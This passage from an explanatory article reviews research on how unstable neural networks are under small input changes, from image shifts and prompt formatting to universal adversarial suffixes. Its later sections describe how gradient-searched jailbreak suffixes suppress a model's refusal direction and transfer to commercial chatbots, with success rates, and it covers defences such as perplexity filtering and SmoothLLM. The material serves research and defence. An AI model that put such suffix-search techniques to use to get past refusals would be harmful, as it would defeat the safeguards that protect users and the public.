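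In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test on newer models. They moved the crop within a larger photograph, so one edge lost a strip of the scene and the opposite edge gained one, as happens when a camera turns slightly. The table gives the share of images whose label changed, first for a random shift and then for the most harmful shift available.

| Model | One pixel, random | One pixel, worst | Nine pixels, random | Nine pixels, worst |
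|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |

The better models are more than twice as stable as ResNet50, an older network. But a huge training set isn't enough to make a model stable. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned web images and was no more stable than ResNet50. Part of its instability may come from the test, in which its images were labelled by comparing them with stored examples instead of using a trained final layer.

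Shifman and Weiss also tested a network whose design guarantees the same output when an image shifts and wraps around, so that the column leaving one side reappears on the other. Real camera movement brings in a new column instead, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When they used this network to find the most similar picture in a collection, the worst one-pixel camera shift changed the result for about one image in ten.

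The paper's own remedy selects the network's input without changing the network itself. A simple formula scores every possible crop of the photograph, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. A small shift usually doesn't change which crop scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. With DINOv2, this reduced the share of labels that changed under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

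Natural photographs also vary in ways that no shift reproduces, such as weather, pose and clutter. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on such photographs, including versions of CLIP that others had fine-tuned to resist small pixel perturbations. These versions averaged 34% on difficult but unaltered photographs and 32% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores. SigLIP2, a newer model family, was the steadiest overall.

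The test sets were deliberately filled with hard cases, so the accuracy figures don't estimate everyday performance. The unaltered photographs are all ones that an earlier classifier had failed on, and Jia and colleagues used a search program to find scene descriptions whose generated pictures fooled a classifier. Comparing the models still suggests that training against pixel perturbations doesn't protect a model from natural variation and may make it more vulnerable.

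### Colons, capitals and typing errors

A prompt's layout can affect a language model's output as much as its content does. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating equivalent layouts. For example, a layout might label the text "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -", and number the options with letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst.

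The median gap was 7.5 points. The largest, 76 points, was for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The gaps persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. If one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points in another.

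Rewording had similar effects on models of that generation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for the chat version of the largest Llama 2 model. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), a more recent comparison, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. They had people and a language model check samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of those checked kept all the information needed to answer them. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

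| Model | Typos, missing or split words | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

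The two commercial models lost less than 2 points to stray characters around the prompt, while the open models lost 5 to 22. Frontier models have therefore become much less sensitive to this kind of formatting, but the commercial models still lost about as much as the open ones when words were damaged. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues warn that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

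These losses are somewhat larger than a typical user would see, because the table reports the worst change in each group. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but hardly changed its sensitivity. Three kinds of word damage lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

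Test results also depend on how the tester reads the answer. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions under 26 ordinary test set-ups. Their average accuracy was 75% in the standard set-up, 60% when an answer had to be right under all six option orders tested, 40% when it had to be right in every prompt format, and 31% when it had to be right under two scoring methods. One method reads the letter the model writes, and the other picks the option whose text the model rates as the most probable continuation. The second method can favour a common phrase over a correct but unusual one, so the drop to 31% partly reflects a change of task, and a person using a chatbot would never switch between the two methods.

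### Which option comes first

The order of options in a multiple-choice question should never affect the answer, so reordering them is a clean test of stability. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examines cases where order does matter. With 20 options, Qwen3 8B gave 99.9% of its probability to three of them on more than 80% of questions, and reordering mostly changed which of these leading options it chose. The answer also changed more often when the model was less certain. Both findings are consistent with order mattering mainly when the margin is small.

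Answers that change are also less likely to be right, so a change is a useful warning about that question. *Maya a1* (2026) reports tests of a model built to choose among listed options. The model was right 79% of the time on questions where it gave the same answer in every order tested, and 42% of the time on the 245 questions where the order changed its answer. After further training, its answers changed on only 68 questions, and its accuracy on those was still 44%.

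A quick check can easily miss unstable questions. Trying the options in two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. These figures overstate how many a quick check catches, because the full test used only six of the roughly 479 million possible orders for the twelve-option questions.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines average accuracy as the mean over all orders, and worst-case accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly in every order. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in every order and the other 20 correctly in half of the orders, its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is 80%. The gap widened as the number of options grew and as models made several decisions in a row. If reordering has an independent 5% chance of changing each choice,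 a task with 20 choices has a 64% chance of at least one change.

Higher accuracy doesn't reliably reduce order sensitivity. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared ways of prompting commercial models and found that accuracy and order sensitivity often didn't change together. In one case, reasoning before answering made a Qwen model more accurate but more uneven across answer positions, and reordering the options changed its answers about as often as before.

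### A fact about cats

Some irrelevant text is neither an accident nor a typical attack. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), searched for harmless sentences that would make models fail at mathematics when added to any problem. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Because R1 was slow and expensive to query, they searched on a cheaper model from the same company, DeepSeek V3. Their method, called CatAttack, has four steps:

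1. Take a problem that V3 solves correctly.
2. Have GPT-4o add text before or after the problem, and check that the problem still means the same.
3. Give the result to V3, and have another model compare its answer with the correct one.
4. If V3 is still right, show GPT-4o the failed attempt and let it try again, up to 20 times.

The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the altered problems also got wrong answers from R1. When people checked these 114, only 60% still meant the same as the original, and R1 had made a real error on about 80% of those. That leaves around 55 problems, or 3% of the starting set.

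Rajeev and colleagues then picked three additions that didn't depend on the problem. These were advice to save at least 20% of earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around 175. The researchers added each to 225 other problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the additions and 4.5% with them, counting a problem as failed if any of the three produced an error.

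The widely quoted tripling of the error rate is weak evidence, because the model had three chances to fail. If it made errors independently at a rate of 1.5%, it would make at least one error in three tries 4.4% of the time, even if the additions had no effect. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the same calculation gives 8.2%, close to the measured 8.0%. The comparison is fair only if the baseline also allowed several tries, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

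The results for single sentences are better evidence, and they show modest effects. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer doubled it. If the paper numbers its sentences consistently, the fact about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of error. R1's baseline error rate is near 1.5%, so each of these ratios is based on a handful of mistakes. The suggested answer also isn't really irrelevant, since it might sway a person too.

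Distracting details lower accuracy more when they look like part of the problem, even if nobody has searched for details that cause errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added sentences, each containing one unneeded number, to school math problems in Bangla. Accuracy fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as the number of added sentences rose. *DAGGER* (2026) tested another set of Bangla problems and found that such details lowered ordinary models' accuracy by up to 41 points. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Reasoning therefore reduces the losses here but is far from eliminating them. The losses may be smaller in English, which most models have seen far more of.

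### The same text, a different answer

Rounding can change a language model's output even when the prompt is unchanged. A model that always picks the most probable token should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. It often doesn't, because computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

BF16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 again rounds down to 1. The order of the additions depends on how many chips share the work and how many requests they process together, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites this grouping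 of requests as a main reason commercial chatbots don't repeat their answers exactly.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always picking the most probable token. In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a certain token and then had these probabilities for the next one:

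| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know". The second continued with "have", which led by a hundredth of a percentage point. From then on the two runs were extending different texts, so their later probabilities would have differed even without further rounding errors. Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If rounding flips one token in a thousand, a 5,000-token answer has a 99% chance of diverging somewhere.

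When a small reasoning model ran in BF16, its replies to more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test diverged at some point across the 12 combinations. Its score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so different working usually led to equally good answers. On a harder contest with only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or about three problems, and the length of the replies varied by thousands of tokens. Rajeev and colleagues reported that their added sentences often made replies much longer, and some of that lengthening could be this ordinary variation.

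Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits cut the share of diverging problems to 2.2%, but it doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues saved about a third of that memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them only for each calculation. Such fixes make the reply to a given prompt repeatable, but they don't make it stable under small changes to the prompt. If "know" and "have" are nearly tied, a trivial change could still reverse their order.

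### What an average leaves out

An ordinary test samples the changes that people tend to make, while an attacker needs only one change that works. The failure rates in the two cases can differ a lot, even when there are few changes to choose from. A random nine-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 4% of images, but for 16% of images at least one shift of that size changed the label.

The difference between random changes and attacks grows with the number of possible changes. OpenCLIP kept its label on 94% of images after a random one-pixel shift, but a similar model failed almost every time when Nie and colleagues could adjust each pixel value separately, even very slightly.

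Text also allows a huge number of changes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, someone could add any of 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token sequences to a prompt. If one in a trillion of these changed a model's answer, there would be 10⁸⁸ that did. Random testing would almost certainly find none of them, but a search guided by the model's scores wouldn't have to rely on luck.

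## What did the universal suffix experiments show about language models?

A few well-chosen tokens, often nonsense, can change a language model's output on many different inputs, including inputs that weren't used to choose them. Researchers first showed this on harmless tasks such as judging film reviews. In 2023, suffixes found on small open models also got several commercial chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. The same set of suffixes succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2% of requests to Claude-2, and in later tests, suffixes transferred poorly to several open models. The comparison with image classifiers only partly holds, because a suffix visibly changes the prompt, while a change to a photograph can be invisible.

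### Three words before a film review

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens, which they call a trigger, that would push a model towards a chosen answer when placed before or after any input. For a film-review classifier and the answer "negative", the problem is:

minimise, over triggers t, the average of loss(t followed by x, "negative") over many positive reviews x.

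This is the text version of the universal image perturbation.

The classifier, a small network of a type common before today's language models, labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly. When every review began with the words "zoning tapping fiennes", it got 29.1% right. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred the search from using sentiment words, so it could not simply insert a word like "terrible". A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

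The experiments also targeted models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on the sentences that did follow from 89.5% to 0.03%, and cut another's from 90.9% to 0.5%, though the second model had not been used to find the word. "Nobody" is an awkward example because it can change what a sentence means. But "championship", which can hardly turn a true statement into a contradiction, reduced both models' accuracy to 0.8%.

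The cause here was largely the training data. Some words occurred much more often in sentences labelled as contradictions, and "nobody" had the strongest link. Wallace and colleagues then took strongly linked words directly from the data, without a search. Adding "no" or "tv" cut one model's accuracy to about 2%. These word patterns resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

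Word associations didn't fully explain why the triggers worked. In a third task, models answered questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. A trigger containing "new york" made one model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Triggers built from words that often appear near answers did barely better than inserting the target answer alone.

### Estimating the effect of one swap

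Words can't be adjusted slightly as pixels can, but the model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If e_a is the embedding of the current token, e_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient at that position, the estimated effect of the swap is:

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the trigger currently contains "the" at (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss for "negative" is (−1.0, 0.5). Replacing "the" with a word at (0.9, −0.3) changes the embedding by (0.7, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is −0.7 − 0.2 = −0.9. For a word at (0.1, 0.4), the estimated change is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The attacker wants a low loss for "negative", so only the first word looks promising.

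This estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to swap single characters. A three-word trigger and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allow about 150,000 single swaps. Measuring each one exactly would take 150,000 runs of the model on every review in the sample, but one gradient calculation per review gives an estimate for all of them.

The estimate is much less reliable for words than for pixels. An attacker can change an image in tiny steps, but swapping a word jumps from one embedding to another, with no word in between where the attacker could check the direction. The word with an estimated effect of −0.9 might raise the loss. Wallace and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the search that kept several candidates with the best estimates and measured their real loss. This helped a lot with reading comprehension and very little with classification.

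Swaps also interact, because the best first word depends on the words that follow it. The linear explanation of adversarial images relies on adding up thousands of tiny effects, but a three-word trigger has only three positions, so each has to contribute a lot. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embedding a small step, as one would with a pixel, and then rounding to the nearest real word. This converged more slowly than the swap estimate.

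### One suffix for five tasks

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, avoided the jumps in another way. During the search, each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the attacker can adjust the weights smoothly. At the end, the token with the most weight in each position becomes part of the suffix. They fitted suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model, using five harmless tasks at once, and then tried them on two other small models. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy without and with the four-token suffix.

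| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (fitted) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91% → 74% | 71% → 42% | 45% → 43% |
| Does one text follow from another? | 83% → 78% | 57% → 43% | 57% → 48% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 77% → 49% | 73% → 28% | 73% → 32% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 74% → 58% | 69% → 68% | 49% → 35% |
| Physical common sense | 64% → 58% | 48% → 47% | 55% → 52% |

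Accuracy fell in every cell, by 1 to 45 points. Several of the small losses mean little because the model was already close to guessing. The biggest losses were in the third task, where about two thirds of the sentence pairs do mean the same, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about a third of the time. Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama ended up with roughly that accuracy. Phi-1.5 also lost exactly 45.3 points with all three suffix lengths, so it probably gave nearly every pair the same answer once any of these suffixes was present.

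Longer suffixes weren't more effective. Qwen2's accuracy on film reviews fell 17 points with four tokens, 16 with six and 12 with ten. The choice of tokens also mattered. Soor and colleagues tested three older methods in the same setting, including a version of the 2019 trigger search, and the resulting suffixes changed Qwen2's accuracy by at most 3 points on every task. The 2019 method had done far more damage when it attacked a smaller network on a single task.

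Soor and colleagues also tested prompts that included four worked examples, and concluded that examples partly protect the models. But on all five tasks, Qwen2 lost more accuracy to the four-token suffix with examples than without them. The results with examples also list identical losses for two tasks at all three suffix lengths, which looks like a copying error, so they are poor evidence on whether examples protect the models.

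### Suffixes that stop refusals

Zou, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known suffix experiment in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They tested whether one suffix could make a chatbot comply with many different requests it had learned to refuse in safety training. They used a gradient-guided search to look for tokens that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

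"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports experiments that fitted a suffix to 25 requests using a single open model, then tested it on 100 new requests. The suffix fitted to Vicuna-7B succeeded on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones. The suffix fitted to Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 88% and 84%. The small drops are strong evidence that the suffixes weren't exploiting quirks of particular wordings.

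The results depended heavily on the search method. Two earlier methods, using the same number of tokens, had success rates of no more than 6% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama-2. A third reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. Testing Llama-2 with only the weakest methods would have made its refusals look almost perfectly stable, just as weak attacks can make image classifiers look misleadingly stable.

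Zou and colleagues had no access to the weights of commercial chatbots, so they relied on transfer from open models. They fitted two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models. They then tried the three suffixes on 388 new requests.

| Suffix used | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
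| Better of the two fitted on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Fitted on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its introduction and summary give other figures, including 53.6% for GPT-4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all five models.

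The last row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together, so the success rate is for an attacker with four tries, not for one universal suffix. The test was also harder on PaLM-2, whose replies varied from run to run. Zou and colleagues checked eight of its replies and counted a success if any of them complied. If each reply had a 10% chance of complying, that rule would give a success rate of 57%. PaLM-2 never complied without a suffix, even in eight tries, so the suffixes clearly had an effect, but its 66% isn't comparable with the other columns.

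The GPT-4 column also shows that the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. If two suffixes with success rates of 34.5% and 29.1% had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 54% of requests. In fact, at least one of all four suffixes succeeded on only 46.9%. Some requests were evidently much closer than others to the point where GPT-4 would comply.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were so much more vulnerable than Claude-2 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A weakness found in Vicuna may have been one it copied from ChatGPT. This fits the evidence that image models share adversarial examples when they learn similar patterns from similar data. PaLM-2's results are harder to explain this way.

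### "Universal" in two senses

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. In the title, "universal" refers to transfer from one model to another. They largely agree with Zou and colleagues that a suffix can work across many requests, since most suffixes fitted on the more vulnerable models also worked on new requests from five different collections.

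Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred poorly between models. They used the same three combinations of source models as the 2023 experiment and fitted three suffixes on each. The suffixes often worked on models whose developers had only fine-tuned them on examples of good replies. They hardly worked on models trained by preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The average increase in harmful replies was zero for three of these models: Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't reliably transfer in either direction even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its larger version, Llama-2-13B-Chat.

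Direct attacks on the preference-trained models often failed too. Three suffixes fitted on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. This result isn't directly comparable with the 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat in the 2023 paper, because the two studies measured different things. Zou and colleagues showed that a highly effective suffix exists for that model, while Meade and colleagues counted how often a fresh run of the search finds one, and most runs didn't. Meade and colleagues also removed near-duplicate requests and used a stricter judge, a model trained to recognize harmful content, where the earlier work had looked for phrases typical of refusals.

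The second study is the better guide to how a model behaves on average, but one effective suffix is enough to show that the model's refusals are not stable in the worst case, however many searches failed. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models may exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Their work also shows that an ordinary safety test can be misleading. They fine-tuned a model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five collections, compared with none for Llama-2 itself. Yet as a group, the models that had learned to refuse only from examples were highly vulnerable to suffixes.

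### A direction for refusal

Part of the explanation lies in how models represent refusal. Each token carries a list of numbers, its activations, through the layers of the network, and every layer adds something to the list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations just after the user's message, where the reply is about to begin. They did so for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

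r = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless ones.

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Adding the direction r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the direction was removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. The direction therefore affects whether a model refuses, rather than merely accompanying refusal. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction.

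If one number largely decides whether a model refuses, that would help explain how a single suffix can affect so many requests. Suppose a model refuses when its activations score above 5 along r, and two unrelated requests score 9 and 7. A suffix that lowers the score by 6 would bring both below 5, so the model would refuse neither. A request's distance above 5 corresponds to the margin in an image classifier.

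Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarizes two such findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because a task is beyond the model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing what it shouldn't. A single direction is therefore a fair approximation for studying suffixes.

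### What makes a suffix work on other requests

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they fitted 100 suffixes to each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 observations per model.

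The similarity in meaning between two requests mattered little to whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. A rise of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by between 1.04 and 1.9, depending on the model and the way of measuring similarity. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every case.

Success depended much more on how far the suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues call this the suffix push, defined as the score along r without the suffix minus the score with it (6 in the example above). A rise of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for Llama-3.2 and by between 13 and 35 for the other three models. Movement at right angles to r had a smaller effect, which was positive for two models and negative for the other two when all the factors were considered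 together.

The request's starting score alone predicted attack success only for Vicuna. Once the analysis controlled for the suffix's push, a higher starting score also predicted a lower chance of success for Qwen and Llama-2, as one would expect if the score measures a margin.

The result about the push is less surprising than its size suggests. A suffix that stops a refusal would be expected to lower a score that controls refusal, so the study partly measures the same event twice. The weak role of meaning is more informative, because meaning could easily have had a strong effect. The share of variation that the factors explained ranged from 19% for Llama-3.2 to 69% for Qwen.

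*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines an earlier step, how information from the suffix reaches the point where the reply begins. Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, whose last few tokens come between the user's text and the reply. The model chooses the first word of its reply using only the information that reaches the last of these tokens.

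Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful suffix attacks on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that followed. Blocking attention to the last template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking it to other parts did so only occasionally. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

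They then measured how much of the attention output at the final template position came from each part of the prompt. If the contributions of the individual tokens add up to a total Y, the share of a group of tokens with combined contribution C is:

dominance = (C · Y) / ‖Y‖².

Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 0), the request (0, 1) and everything else (0, 2). The total is (4, 3), with a squared length of 25. The suffix's dominance is 16/25, or 64%. The request's is 12%, and everything else accounts for 24%. The shares always add up to 100%.

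Adversarial suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of other text in the same place, including instructions that people had written to get round refusals, and the request's own share shrank to almost nothing. This fits well with the findings about the refusal direction, since the refusal score should be low if little information about the request reaches the position where the reply begins. It would also explain why the request's meaning matters so little to whether a suffix works.

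Dominance also helps to explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues fitted 1,200 suffixes to one request each, then tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Across 350 of these suffixes, dominance in one of the later layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked. The relationship held even among attempts that ended in a refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained, and most of the evidence comes from one model with two billion parameters.

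### Is a 20-token suffix a small change?

The suffixes in the 2023 experiment were about 20 tokens long, which can be longer than the request itself, so anyone reading the prompt would notice them immediately. In this respect they resemble a sticker on a road sign more than the altered panda image. If adversarial examples matter because an imperceptible change gives a completely different output, it is fair to object that these suffixes don't show this.

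The objection is right that suffixes are visible, but even for photographs, a perturbation's small norm is only a proxy for leaving the correct output unchanged. Adding nonsense to a film review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film, and adding it to a request doesn't change what the person is asking for. A rule against harmful replies applies to every input, so the length of a suffix doesn't excuse breaking it.

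A suffix is also a small change by one reasonable measure, the number of options open to the attacker. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. An attacker who can move each value in a 224-by-224 colour image up or down by one brightness step, or leave it alone, has more than 10⁷¹⁰⁰⁰ options, even though the change to the image is invisible and the suffix is obvious.

Some attacks on text meet the stricter standard too. Ebrahimi and colleagues altered news stories that a character-level classifier was sorting into four topics, changing at most 10% of the characters and about 4% on average. The classifier got 98% of the altered stories wrong. People's median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones. Sometimes a single wrong letter was enough to fool the classifier.

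Replacing whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, they could fool a film-review classifier with one or two changes on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. One of these reviews called "Enigma" a "good" name for a deliberately obscure film, and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier. The classifier was therefore fairly stable when one or two words were replaced in the way that comes closest to preserving meaning. The search for replacements was limited, so such changes may exist for more than 2% of the reviews.

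Refusals can also be sensitive to tiny changes. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that a one-character change to the chat template, which ordinary chatbot users cannot edit, made six of eight open models comply more often with harmful requests. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were almost unaffected.

These results support the claim that language models can change their output completely because of text that has no bearing on the right answer. This is narrower than the conclusion people often draw from the suffix experiments. Whether a change that a reader would call slight can have the same effect depends on the model and the kind of change, and the suffixes of 2023 are poor evidence on that point.

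### How far the comparison with images holds

The most important similarity between attacks on image classifiers and on language models is that searching for an adversarial input works far better than trying random changes. The gradient makes the search effective in both cases, though it is a much less precise guide for text.

Adversarial changes to text or images can work on many inputs and carry over to other models, but they can also fit one model too closely. When Wallace and colleagues removed any single token from a reading-comprehension trigger, it worked less well on the model they had fitted it to, but some shortened triggers worked better on a different model. For "where" questions, the success rate on that model rose from no more than 31% to 51%. The smallest image perturbations also fit one model too closely.

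A stable radius can't be defined in the same way for text, because text has no agreed measure of distance. Counting added tokens is a bad substitute, since four can do more harm than ten. Attacks on text also succeed less reliably than attacks on images. An attacker with full access to an undefended image classifier can fool it on nearly every photograph, whereas Meade and colleagues often failed to find any working suffix for a model whose weights they had.

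The failures also differ. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon has failed to recognize what is in the picture, and the film-review classifier given "zoning tapping fiennes" similarly failed to recognize the review's sentiment. A chatbot that complies after a suffix usually answers the request it was given, so it has processed the request well enough to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the activations could still mark the request as harmful supports this. In these cases the unstable part is the choice between complying and refusing, which safety training added to a model that could already do both.

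## Can a language model be made stable, and how would one know?

Developers can make it much harder to get dangerous text out of a chatbot, mostly by putting separate filters around the model. The model inside the filters remains unstable, and no practical method can prove that it will keep refusing a request however an attacker words it. The evidence for a defence is therefore usually a low attack success rate, which may only mean that the attackers were weak.

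### Filtering improbable text

Suffixes found by computer search usually look like nonsense, so a simple defence is to reject prompts that a language model finds very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave each token.

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 50,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is their geometric mean, 1,000, which a filter would easily catch. If the request were 980 tokens long, the same suffix would raise the perplexity only to about 23. The filter therefore needs to check short stretches of text separately.

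Filtering requires only one run of a small model, and it works well against nonsense. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that filtering cut the success of searched suffixes to nearly zero. But it reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack by only 32% across four chatbots. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewording a request in fluent prose until another complies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) likewise describes perplexity filters as good at isolating improbable prompts but less effective against other attacks.

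### Ten altered copies and a vote

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues proposed, relies on the fragility of the suffixes themselves. For some kinds of alteration, randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. The defence has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy.
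3. Have a judge program label each reply as harmful or harmless.
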